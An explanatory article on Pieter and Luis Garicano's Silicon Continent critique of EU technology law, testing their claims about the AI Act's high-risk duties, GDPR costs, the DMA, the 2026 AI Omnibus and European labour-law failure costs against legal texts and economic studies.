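# Pieter Garicano and the Silicon Continent critique of EU AI regulation

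## The writers, their newsletter and the EU laws they criticise

Silicon Continent is a weekly Substack newsletter by Pieter Garicano, a magazine editor, and Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament (MEP). They argue that the European Union's own rules are a large part of the reason it trails the United States in technology. Complying with EU digital law, above all the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence) and the GDPR (its privacy law), is a fixed cost that Google can absorb but a start-up often cannot. In their view, the rules therefore protect big American firms from competition and slow Europe's use of AI. They also argue that labour law discourages European companies from taking large risks by making failed projects expensive to close, as do the national rules that still divide the single market.

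### Two writers and a weekly post

Pieter Garicano is the managing editor of Works in Progress, a magazine about technology, economic growth and the history of both, which is part of the payments company Stripe. Garicano and Garicano disclose this on the newsletter's "about" page and add that Pieter will not write about payments or other matters related to Stripe's business, and that the opinions in the newsletter are not necessarily his employer's. He also received a grant from the Emergent Ventures programme, which he said would let him work on the newsletter full time for a few months. In a Works in Progress podcast about Europe's economy, he described himself as "a European who moved to America a few years ago".

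Luis Garicano has the longer public record. By his own account, he took a doctorate in economics at the University of Chicago, taught for a decade at its business school, and is now a professor of public policy at the London School of Economics (LSE). He studies how organisations divide up knowledge and talent, and how that affects productivity. He was an MEP from 2019 to 2022, a vice-president of the centrist group Renew Europe, and coordinated its work on the economic and monetary affairs committee. He was in the Parliament when the European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, but left before the law passed. The work he lists from the Parliament was on banks, the euro and the pandemic recovery fund.

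The two men started the newsletter in 2024, after many conversations between Washington, where Pieter was living, and London. They wanted to understand why the EU was falling behind Asia and the US in AI, innovation and growth. They promised hard data, mostly from economics, along with case studies, and warned that offering solutions would be "much harder".

The Garicanos started from the Draghi report, and a passage from it heads the newsletter's "about" page. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, wrote the report at the Commission's request and published it in September 2024 as *The Future of European Competitiveness*. It runs to about 400 pages and, according to the Irish Examiner's *Mario Draghi and Patrick Collison join to form Rhine Group think tank*, makes proposals on energy, industrial strategy, defence, digital infrastructure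 and capital markets. In the passage on the "about" page, Draghi attributes most of the productivity gap between the EU and the US to the technology sector. If he is right, the laws that govern technology are an obvious possible cause, but a small technology sector could have several causes, and the size of the gap doesn't show whether regulation is one of them.

Silicon Continent's archive shows twelve posts between mid-April and early July 2025. Luis Garicano wrote eight alone and two with co-authors, mostly on money, banking, energy and the single market, and Pieter wrote the other two. Pieter also wrote the newsletter's opening case against the AI Act, *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*. He writes in the first person, gives his own email address and calls for the law's repeal, and another newsletter writer, Harold Godsoe, credits the piece to him by name. Pieter also wrote the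 post on the costs of failure and a Works in Progress article that blames restrictive labour laws for the weakness of Europe's most advanced firms.

Luis wrote the post on the GDPR and has kept making its argument. In August 2026 he told Il Foglio, in *The bicycle belongs to Draghi* (2026), that Google finds the costs of compliance manageable, but that they are "a major obstacle" for a small start-up trying to grow in Italy or Spain.

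Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* is the source of one of the newsletter's much-cited themes, that Brussels cannot undo its own laws. The post is written in the first person and reports on two weeks at AI conferences in Hong Kong and Palo Alto, but the text never names the writer. It is therefore safer to credit the post to the newsletter than to either man.

### The Rhine Group

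Luis is also executive director of the Rhine Group, a think tank that Draghi and Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder and chief executive, launched on 24 August 2026. Draghi and Collison co-chair the group, which has about 55 members from business, universities and the media. Eurometal's *Rhine Group*, a reprint of a report by the news service Contexte, gave 20 to 23 September as the dates of the first session. The founders chose Geneva as the group's base, according to Il Foglio's *Economists and start-up founders to reform the EU* (2026).

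The Rhine Group's founders open their founding statement by pointing out that four of the world's fifty largest technology companies are European. They warn that if stagnation continues, European states will gradually lose the ability to pay for defence, health care and pensions. Members receive research papers in advance and discuss them under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Luis told Euronews, in *Draghi's new Rhine Group wants to fix Europe. But how?* (2026), that the aim was to stop a slow decline. He explained the timing to Il Foglio by saying that Donald Trump's election and the wars had drawn attention away from Draghi's reforms.

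Pieter is not one of the three leaders the group names, and the launch reports in the Irish Examiner and Contexte do not mention him. He is linked to the group indirectly through Collison, who runs the company that owns Works in Progress.

The fullest objection came three days after the launch. Alberto Alemanno (2026), in *Whose Europe Is Draghi's Rhine Group Building?*, agrees with the founders that Europe is falling behind technologically and that much of the Draghi agenda has stalled. He attributes the delay to political disagreement rather than a lack of experts, because common borrowing, industrial subsidies and simpler regulation all move money and power between countries and between social groups. He argues that a closed forum cannot settle questions that Europeans have yet to decide publicly. He also objects to the opening statistic, because measuring Europe by its number of giant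 technology companies leads almost automatically to calls for more scale, more concentrated capital and fewer constraints on firms that want to dominate. Alemanno sees the same leaning in a 2025 essay, *The Constitution of Innovation*, where Luis and two other members of the group argue that the EU has "confused regulation with progress" and should put prosperity first.

His other complaint is about the membership. Of 54 published members, he could connect only one, the former Estonian president Toomas Hendrik Ilves, with a country that joined the EU in 2004 or later. There were many bankers, investors and executives, but no comparable representation of organised labour or consumer groups. Alemanno pointed out that Collison also sits on the board of Meta, but added that none of this disqualifies anyone.

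The Rhine Group cannot pass laws, so it cannot formally "settle" Europe's economic model, but some of its members now hold public positions. Its *Members* page lists Benoît Cœuré, who heads France's competition authority, and Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI. A private discussion among such people can shape what officials later propose. Alemanno objects to who gets to decide and to what they count as success. Neither his objection nor the group's influence bears on whether the AI Act or the GDPR costs as much as the Garicanos say.

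A columnist in The Irish Times made the related argument that Collison has no democratic mandate, and that the EU is slow because its founders wanted slow cooperation between states that had fought each other. On this view, divided sovereignty is the real constraint on growth, and deregulation would not remove it. Luis's view is somewhat similar. When Il Foglio asked him whether Europe needed deregulation, he called the word "controversial" and said the problem was that EU rules leave a national layer on top, which duplicates rules and fragments markets.

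ERA Portal Austria's *Four new members join Mario Draghi's Rhine Group* (2026) reported that by 7 September the group had invited four more people, after criticism that it underrepresented central and eastern Europe. They were a Romanian technology entrepreneur, a Ukrainian manager at a defence start-up, a French-Bulgarian economist at Harvard and the Polish co-founder of the AI voice company ElevenLabs. The invitations were the closest thing to a reply from the group, and they addressed part of the complaint about geography but not the lack of unions or consumers. On 25 September, in *Rhine Group* (2026), an article for the German magazine Surplus, Alemanno still described it as a private club set up to do the work of public institutions.

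### What the three laws do

The oldest of the laws the Garicanos criticise is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. It governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. They must collect such data for a stated purpose and take no more than that purpose needs. People also have a right not to have a machine alone make decisions that significantly affect them. Silicon Continent's example is software that tailors lessons to each child. Its developer would like to record everything a pupil does, which is hard to justify under these rules. The developer also could not easily let the software decide a pupil's path without a human check.

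The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses market power by setting conduct rules for the largest online platforms, known as gatekeepers. A company's size and turnover help determine whether it counts as one. In the podcast with Pieter, Sam Bowman, a founding editor of Works in Progress, gave the example that the law restricts Google's freedom to place its own Maps results on its search pages. The Commission enforces the DMA itself. In 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaches, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025).

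Then there is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the EU adopted in the spring of 2024 and which applies in stages from February 2025. The Council's own summary, which Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, quotes, is that "the higher the risk to cause harm to society, the stricter the rules". Kaminski and Selbst (2025), two American law professors, describe its core as product-safety law. It treats an AI system somewhat as older EU laws treat a lift or a toy, as a thing whose maker must show that it is safe before selling it. The use of the system decides which of four tiers it falls into:

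- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these uses outright. Social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character, is one.
- High risk. The provider (the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market) must meet a long list of duties and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system satisfies the Act's requirements. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has duties too. An AI tutor that evaluates pupils belongs here.
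- Limited risk. The duties are light and mostly about openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. A basic chatbot is the usual case.
- Minimal risk. A spam filter, for instance, which the Act leaves almost untouched.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks), such as the models behind chatbots. Its rules depend on what a model can do rather than how it is used. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties.

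### How the EU makes such laws

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose a law of this kind. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, each work out a position on the proposal. They then negotiate a common text with the Commission present, and both must approve it.

The AI Act took three years to go through the legislative process. Citing an interview with Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, Silicon Continent reports that the Council was one week from finalising its version when ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers then added a chapter on general-purpose models to the nearly finished text under what Mazzini called "enormous time pressure", as the mandates of the Commission and the Parliament were due to end in 2024. Silicon Continent concedes that the rush cannot explain everything it dislikes about the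 Act, since the high-risk categories were already there before ChatGPT.

All three laws are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires each state to pass its own law. In the podcast, Pieter mistakenly called the AI Act and the other big technology laws directives, and blamed fragmented enforcement on that. His explanation is wrong, but his complaint about fragmentation is right for the AI Act, which leaves most enforcement to national authorities. Each of the 27 states must have at least one authority that polices the market and one that supervises the organisations carrying out conformity assessments. The GDPR also relies on national authorities, and Pieter gave the example of a case in which the Irish authority approved something that its Austrian and German counterparts rejected. The complaint is wrong for the DMA, because the Commission imposes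 the fines.

*Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* offers a theory of why such laws accumulate. The EU's budget is about 1% of its national income and it has no direct power to tax, so ambitious officials in Brussels build careers by passing rules rather than spending money. Repealing a law means asking the people who negotiated its details to admit a mistake. The writer concluded that the system has "no mechanism to encourage self-correction".

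In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, including an AI Omnibus that amends the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported that the Parliament had adopted its position, which included a new ban on systems that make sexually explicit images of real people without their consent, and that negotiations with the Council could begin. One session broke down over products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and connected cars. According to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, the Parliament wanted to exempt AI in these products from the Act's additional requirements, but neither the Council nor the Commission would support the exemption.

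The Parliament passed the AI Omnibus in June 2026, so the EU reopened the law within about two years of adopting it, which is not what one would expect from the theory. The amendments themselves fit the theory better. The main change gave companies more time before the high-risk rules apply, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a critical article in Verfassungsblog, called the amendments "more cosmetic than real".

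## The AI Act's high-risk rules: the case for repeal and the case for keeping them

Pieter Garicano published *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act* in October 2024, two months after the law entered into force and nearly two years before its high-risk rules were due to apply. He wanted the EU to repeal the Act and start again before then. He based his case on two examples, a start-up with an AI tutor and a bank with an AI teller.

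### The tutor, the teller and the cookie machine

The tutor is a high-risk system because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes education. Pieter lists fourteen duties for the start-up. It needs a risk-management system, suitable training data, extensive technical documentation, automatic logs, outputs that a user can interpret, a way for a human to oversee and stop the system, protection against cyberattack, and a quality-management system that includes monitoring after sale. It must keep the records for ten years. It must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, pass a conformity assessment with a designated authority, submit a fundamental rights impact assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and register in an EU database. A mistake could bring a fine of €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher.

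If the bank's AI teller uses real-time biometric information, Pieter writes, two people must separately confirm each identification before the bank can act on it, so the AI teller needs more staff than the human it replaces.

He then counts at least 55 regulators, including a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority in each of the 27 member states, plus the Commission's AI Office. All of them must have staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and several other fields. The EU was already struggling to recruit such people in Brussels, and Pieter doubts that Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, a thinly populated German state, would do better. Many of the definitions and codes also did not exist yet, and he cites an estimate that the Act would need 60 to 70 further pieces of legislation.

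Pieter shows why a fixed compliance cost favours large firms with an example from the newsletter's post on the GDPR, in which a law requires everyone who bakes cookies to buy a $1 million machine that Google can afford but the local bakery can't. A bill of €100,000 comes to one cent per customer for a firm with ten million customers, and €100 each for a firm with a thousand. Large firms also have the lawyers to deal with 27 national authorities. He thinks the gains from AI are too large for the Act to stop innovation, but he expects AI to spread slowly, through incumbents, and to reach the public sector last.

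Pieter's examples reflect a broader objection to the Act's whole method. AI is a general-purpose technology, and he compares the Act to a hypothetical mid-19th-century law that classed home appliances as a high-risk use of electricity. Nobody could have known then how valuable a dishwasher would be, and the law might have prevented its invention. He also thinks the Act is hardest on the most valuable systems, those that do sophisticated work without supervision. His rule of thumb is that any AI able to make a decision affecting someone will count as high-risk, while uses such as spam filtering and text formatting will not.

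The electricity comparison is a stronger argument about timing than about principle. The EU regulates dishwashers as products, and manufacturers must assess their electrical safety before selling them. But those rules followed decades of experience with appliances, whereas the AI Act's list of high-risk uses dates from 2021, before most of the products existed. Pieter Garicano's rule of thumb is too broad. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. An agent that writes software or books travel makes decisions with real effects but falls into none of them.

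### The examples against the text

The bank teller example mostly fails. The two-person rule is in Article 14(5). *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, limits it to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. These pick an unknown person out of a database, typically at a distance. Point 1(a), which Statewatch's *Annex I* reprints, excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A teller that compares a customer's face with the photograph on file is only confirming the customer's identity, so the rule doesn't apply.

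The two-person requirement would apply to a bank if cameras identified everyone who walked into the branch. Even then, two people would have to confirm the match, not supervise the teller all day. Pieter took his quotation from the Act's preamble. The same passage, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two people can include the person operating the system. Pieter mentions the biometric condition in the body of his post, but he opens by saying, without qualification, that an AI bank teller needs two human monitors.

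Banks have a much lighter duty when they use ordinary chatbots. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that from August 2026 banks would have to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. An AI teller that decided who got a loan would need human oversight, because assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but it would not need two people to oversee it.

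The tutor example holds up much better, although three of the fourteen duties are wrong or overstated for a European start-up:

- **The outside certificate.** *Article 43* in the European Commission's edition tells providers of education systems to carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside body. The Commission can change this later by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law.
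- **The rights assessment.** Article 27 puts this duty on certain deployers. The European Commission's *Recital 96* names public bodies, private providers of public services such as education, and users of some banking and insurance systems. For the tutor, the school would normally do the assessment.
- **The authorised representative.** Article 22 requires one only from providers established outside the EU.

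The fine is also much smaller than Pieter's figure. Under Article 99(6), small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two caps. For a start-up with €2 million in revenue, the maximum is €60,000 rather than €15 million.

The count of 55 authorities also needs correcting. A company that assesses its own AI tutor does not deal with the 27 notifying authorities, which supervise outside assessors. Any of the 27 market surveillance authorities can still investigate a product sold in its country. Some countries have divided that work further, and a reader of Silicon Continent pointed out that Ireland alone had reached 15 AI regulators.

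A 2026 change to EU law strengthens this part of Pieter's argument. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the final text of the AI Omnibus, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If Google sells a tutor that runs on its own Gemini model, it answers only to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds its tutor on Gemini still answers to the national authorities. The company with its own model therefore has fewer regulators to deal with, although the AI Office may turn out to be the stricter supervisor.

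### What the tutor still owes

Eleven of the fourteen duties remain, and the start-up must still carry out its own conformity assessment. It has to document its data and design, log what the system does, manage risks and quality, build in human oversight, and keep monitoring the product once schools are using it. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so the tutor can't detect that a child is frustrated and adapt.

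*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The estimate warrants some caution because it comes second-hand from a short news article and originates with the institution that proposed the law. If it is roughly right, compliance for the cookie machine would cost far less than $1 million. But the cost is fixed, so €40,000 that would be negligible to Microsoft might force a start-up with three employees to delay hiring a fourth.

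The cost can also recur. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. Software companies often revise their products, and an AI tutor whose developer switches to a better model every few months could need repeated assessments.

EU lawmakers now accept part of the complaint. In the preamble to the AI Omnibus, they concede that delays in issuing technical standards and setting up national authorities had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Standards turn a vague duty, such as adequate risk management, into a list that an engineer can follow. They matter most to small firms, because without them a start-up has to pay someone to interpret the law.

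Nobody can yet measure how the high-risk rules affect European start-ups, because the rules still don't apply. Pieter's own post has a similar problem. He describes a government department that built a chatbot to search its archives and shut it down on legal advice, but that happened before any high-risk duty existed. He also acknowledges that Meta blamed data protection law, and Apple the Digital Markets Act, for holding products back from Europe.

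The best evidence so far is what companies say they will do. According to Silicon Continent's September 2025 post, an American entrepreneur said he would keep his tutoring product out of Europe because it would soon be illegal there. He was wrong about the law, except on emotion detection. But Europe still loses a product when a firm stays away because it misunderstands the law, and long, unfinished rules are easy to misunderstand.

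### Why the law survives

That post, *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, attributes the Act's survival to officials who advance by making laws and are reluctant to admit mistakes in them. It gives the example of a director-general, the head of a Commission department, who is responsible for housing. The Commission has little power over housing, so a director-general who hopes for promotion to a stronger department, such as trade or competition, proposes a law. MEPs help because legislating is their job, and national ministers agree because they want to do something without fighting interest groups at home.

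In the comments at Silicon Continent, one reader objected to the part about ministers, writing that governments often want to protect their own businesses and that a blocking minority in the Council is not hard to assemble. It takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The reader's point is a good objection to the theory as an account of how laws pass, since no such group stopped the AI Act, but it is weaker against the claim about repeal. Four large or medium-sized countries that like the Act can use the same rule to block its abolition.

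A bigger gap in the theory is that it doesn't distinguish between a law kept because the lawmakers who passed it are too proud to undo it and one kept because most governments and MEPs still want it.

In September 2025 Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter, told the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung that the EU should "stop it and undo what already applies—or change it substantially", as Silicon Continent quotes him. He had come to doubt whether AI should be regulated as a technology at all, and thought closing specific gaps in existing law would have been better. His reversal is awkward for the theory that officials stubbornly defend the laws they write. But he had already left the Commission for a research post at MIT, and an official who changes his mind after leaving fits the theory quite well.

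Mazzini's regret is weaker evidence against the high-risk rules than it might seem. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon reads the interview as aimed especially at the chapter on general-purpose models, which was added late. Mazzini's own team drew up the high-risk categories before the rush that followed ChatGPT. He was milder when Spence interviewed him for *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, asking how to regulate AI without stifling innovation rather than whether to regulate it.

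### The case for rules before harm

Pieter describes the Act as a refusal to let free individuals take their own risks. That complaint is fair when a law protects adults from products they choose, but much less convincing for the uses in Annex III. A pupil doesn't choose the software a school buys, and a job applicant usually has no say in how an employer sorts applications. The official reason for including schools, given in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, is that AI systems used there can determine the course of a person's education and career, and that bad ones can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

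The harm is also hard to repair afterwards. If a faulty system holds a child back for two years, the child cannot recover that time. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software made the decision, let alone that it marked down everyone from a certain district. Some of the duties on Pieter's list exist for this reason. Logs and technical documentation let a regulator or a court reconstruct what happened, and without them even a system of penalties after the event would be hard to run. One of Pieter's readers commented under his post that if an AI is going to teach children, some safety testing and paperwork seem reasonable.

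Mario Draghi and other critics would rather judge AI systems by the harm they actually do. That approach needs good rules on who pays for damage, which the EU has stopped trying to write for AI. The Commission removed the proposed AI Liability Directive from its 2025 work programme, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*. Repealing the high-risk rules as well would leave people to rely on older laws on discrimination, data protection and defective products. Mazzini thinks lawmakers could amend those laws where necessary, but defenders of the Act can reply that nobody has yet proposed the amendments.

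Defenders also argue that common rules make buyers trust AI and let a firm sell the same product across the EU. The second argument answers Pieter's complaint about fragmentation. Under the Act, a start-up faces one set of rules, enforced separately in 27 countries. If the EU repealed the Act without replacing it, each national parliament could write its own rules. The argument about trust is weaker. A school may be more willing to buy an AI tutor that meets a legal standard, but the standards are late, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026.

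The Act also covers less than its critics suggest. Most software falls outside Annex III, and even within the listed areas Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task. Pieter cites one of these exemptions, for tools that polish the language of a document, as proof that the Act allows only trivial uses. An AI tutor that profiles each pupil can't use these exemptions, but one that only explains fractions on request, and assesses nobody, probably isn't on the list in the first place.

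The case for keeping the high-risk rules is strongest on which areas to regulate and weakest on how to regulate them. Someone can believe that children and job applicants need protection in advance and still doubt that fourteen duties, written before the products existed, are the best way to provide it. Vera Lúcia Raposo, writing in Verfassungsblog, criticises the demands on high-risk systems as excessive but does not want to leave those systems unregulated.

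### Repeal, pause or amendment

The critics have asked for different things. Pieter wanted the EU to bring forward a review planned for 2029 and start from scratch. Erixon, who writes for the free-trade think tank ECIPE, also suggested cancelling the Act and presenting a better one. In a speech on 16 September 2025, Draghi called only for the EU to suspend the high-risk phase "until we better understand its drawbacks".

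The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) responded to Draghi by arguing that a delay leaves the law's design flaws in place, and that the law needs a mechanism for tracking its effects and adjusting to them. A pause also won't by itself reveal the rules' drawbacks, because nobody gains experience with rules that don't apply.

Pieter also mentioned a more limited option, the Commission's power to amend Annex III. The September 2025 post goes further, saying that the Commission could suspend large parts of the law by reclassifying systems. This overstates the power, because Article 7 lets the Commission remove a use from the list only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council can then veto the change within three months. The Commission could not use this power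 to delete the education rules simply because it thought them too expensive.

The EU chose to delay the high-risk rules and eased some requirements. Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. They signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including education and hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on whether anyone has learned what Draghi wanted to know.

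The European Union did not change Annex III. The tutor is still high-risk and has as many duties as before, but several of them are now lighter for small firms. A start-up can use a simplified form for its technical documentation, and most small and medium-sized companies can run a simpler quality-management system, which previously only the very smallest could do. Somewhat larger companies, which the EU calls small mid-caps, now get the lower cap on most fines too.

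Makers of industrial machinery gained the most. Their products move almost entirely out of the Act and into machinery safety law, which the Commission must update with equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Medical devices, the other main sticking point in the negotiations according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, stay in the Act. The Commission has until August 2027 to identify duties for these devices that overlap with existing law and can be limited.

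The Omnibus also partly addresses the problem of learning during a pause. By August 2027, each country must take part in at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies try out systems under an authority's supervision. More companies can test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. If the authorities publish what they find, the EU could have some evidence on costs and harms before the main deadline.

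The transitional rules favour companies already selling AI systems. An AI tutor put on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its developer significantly changes the design, while one launched on or after that date must comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include those sold to state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

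## Why Europe lacks large technology firms: data protection, competition rules and labour law

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, but the GDPR has applied since May 2018, so economists have had time to measure its effects. Luis Garicano relies on their work in his Silicon Continent post on the GDPR. He writes that he welcomes the law as a consumer but, as an economist, expects it to make data more expensive to handle and leave companies with less information for finding customers. He also expects it to split the single market, because member states can set their own privacy rules in 15 areas.

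### What the GDPR did to firms

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms in the same industry, before and after the GDPR took effect. They attributed the gap that opened between the two groups to the law. After two years, EU firms stored 26% less data than the American firms and used 15% less computing power.

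They then estimated that data would have to become 20% more expensive for firms to cut back that far. Larger firms faced smaller increases, which supports Luis's claim that the law favours them. But storing data is a small part of what most companies spend, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.5%, or about €16 billion a year across the industries studied. Luis's post cites the working paper for the 26%, 15% and 20%, but does not mention the rise in total production costs, which makes the GDPR look like a minor burden for the average firm. However, the calculation covers only what existing firms pay to make their existing products, so it leaves out products that firms never launched.

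As evidence of missing products and companies, Luis cites a 2021 study of venture capital by Jia, Jin and Wagman. According to his summary, the number of venture deals per month in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US after the GDPR took effect, and early-stage deals fell by 34%. These are short-run effects, as the study's title indicates, and some investors may have delayed deals until they saw how regulators would apply the law.

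Because the comparison is with the US, a boom in American deals would produce the same gap without any decline in Europe. Luis reports an even larger fall, 34.2%, relative to the rest of the world, which makes a purely American explanation less likely. The US comparison may also understate the damage, because American start-ups with European customers must obey the GDPR too. Garicano, Holmström and Petit later wrote in *The Constitution of Innovation* that the law reduced "technology venture investment" by 26%, but in Luis's own summary that figure refers to the number of deals, not the amount invested.

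The reported effect on mobile apps is larger. According to Luis, Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps on Google Play disappeared after the GDPR and that the entry of new ones fell by half. Apps launched afterwards had about a quarter more users each, so many of the missing ones would probably have attracted few people, though nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed. The remaining apps also became somewhat less intrusive. The law worked as intended if it drove out apps whose business was collecting data without a good reason.

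The best support for the cookie-machine argument comes from Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, who studied the outside vendors that websites use for tasks such as advertising. Websites cut their use of these vendors by 15% and tended to keep the biggest, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining most. Luis acknowledges that the effect faded over time, although it persisted in the category that matters most to regulators. A temporary rise is a much smaller problem than a permanent one, and part of this rise may have come from cautious websites dropping unfamiliar vendors in the first months.

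Luis also describes a small Spanish company whose database of business contacts shrank from 300,000 firms to 15,000 on the day the GDPR took effect, because it needed explicit consent. But Demirer and colleagues point out that consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data. A firm can sometimes rely on its legitimate business interests instead, so the company may have deleted more than it had to.

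The studies do not measure most of the benefits the law is meant to provide. Demirer and colleagues state that they measured costs to firms, not the value of privacy to consumers. Luis similarly concedes that the evidence shows failure "for firms, if not consumers". A law that reduces the number of apps can still be worth having, but judging whether it is requires an estimate of what people gain from it, which economists find hard to make.

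Timing is a bigger problem with blaming the GDPR for Europe's lack of technology giants. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before the law took effect in 2018. It may have made it harder for European firms to catch up, but it cannot have caused them to fall behind.

### Luis's remedies and the Digital Omnibus

Luis wants to revise the GDPR rather than abolish it. He would loosen its limits on collecting and reusing data, because AI developers often find unforeseen uses for it. He would also make Brussels solely responsible for enforcement, give start-ups and researchers lighter rules, require regular reviews of the law's economic effects, and bring the law closer to California's privacy act.

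The Commission's Digital Omnibus took up some of this criticism. According to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), information would count as personal data only if the organisation holding it could identify the person. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the records to an AI developer that had no means of identifying the patients, the GDPR would no longer cover the developer's copy.

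National governments rejected that change. By May 2026 their draft had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their final position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data and add rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Companies with a legitimate interest could train AI on personal data without consent, but people would have a right to object. The Commission would also report on whether the duties are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms. The two sides can negotiate only after Parliament settles its position, which should happen in February 2027.

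Luis would therefore get easier AI training and a report about small firms, but no unified enforcer. Easier training may not help the companies he has in mind, because permission to train on personal data most benefits companies that already hold a lot of it. He names Google and Meta as having that advantage.

Truth on the Market had argued that exemptions would achieve little without institutional reform, because the authorities that interpreted the GDPR broadly would read the exemptions narrowly. That is a good argument for Luis's proposal to move enforcement to Brussels, if a central authority would read the exemptions more generously.

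In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that defends the GDPR, welcomed the governments' early cuts but still called for rejecting the Omnibus entirely. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argues that companies invest where they can trust the rules and predict enforcement, so competitiveness depends on good regulation. Luis could accept much of that, since he complains that national authorities make the law unpredictable.

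### The Digital Markets Act

The Garicanos have written much less about the DMA, and mostly in passing. The cookie machine is a poor analogy for this law, which imposes duties on gatekeepers, not start-ups. The evidence against the DMA includes Apple's decision to hold products back from Europe, which Pieter mentions in his post on the AI Act. Such decisions do leave European customers worse off, although Apple has an obvious interest in blaming a law that restricts it.

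Some of Luis's own evidence supports the DMA. If Google and Facebook gained market share because of the GDPR, the case for a law that constrains only the largest platforms is stronger, though this does not prove that the DMA works.

### Pieter's explanation: the cost of failure

Pieter Garicano argues that Europe lacks large technology firms mainly because closing a failed project costs European companies so much that they avoid risky ones. This explanation has little to do with digital law. He makes the argument in Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs*, a response to the British entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, who had blamed a lack of experienced founders and bold investors, and too many American buyouts. Pieter thinks the shortages of founders and capital are symptoms of this problem.

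He gives the example of two large companies, one in California and one in Germany, that are considering the same project. It costs $15 million and has a one-in-five chance of earning $100 million. If it fails, the Californian company pays $1 million in restructuring costs and the German one $10 million. For a restructuring cost of R million dollars, the expected profit in millions is

0.2 × 100 − 15 − 0.8 × R = 5 − 0.8R.

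The Californian company can expect to make $4.2 million from the project, while the German one can expect to lose $3 million. Both are equally willing to take risks, but the German company is right to turn the project down.

The result changes sign at a restructuring cost of $6.25 million, so a lot depends on the tenfold difference. Pieter took it from Coatanlem and Coste (2024), in *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation*, two French entrepreneurs who estimated that restructuring costs about ten times as much in western Europe as in the US. In his later essay, Works in Progress' *Why Europe doesn’t have a Tesla* (2026), Pieter uses their newer figures, which show a smaller gap. If the American cost stays at $1 million and the others rise in proportion, his example gives these results:

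| Country | Months of pay per worker laid off | Restructuring cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | $1.0 million | +$4.2 million |
| Germany | 31 | $4.4 million | +$1.5 million |
| France | 38 | $5.4 million | +$0.7 million |
| Italy | 52 | $7.4 million | −$0.9 million |
| Spain | 62 | $8.9 million | −$2.1 million |

On the newer figures, the German company and a French one should go ahead with the project, though it is worth much less to them than to the Californian company. The Italian and Spanish companies should still reject it.

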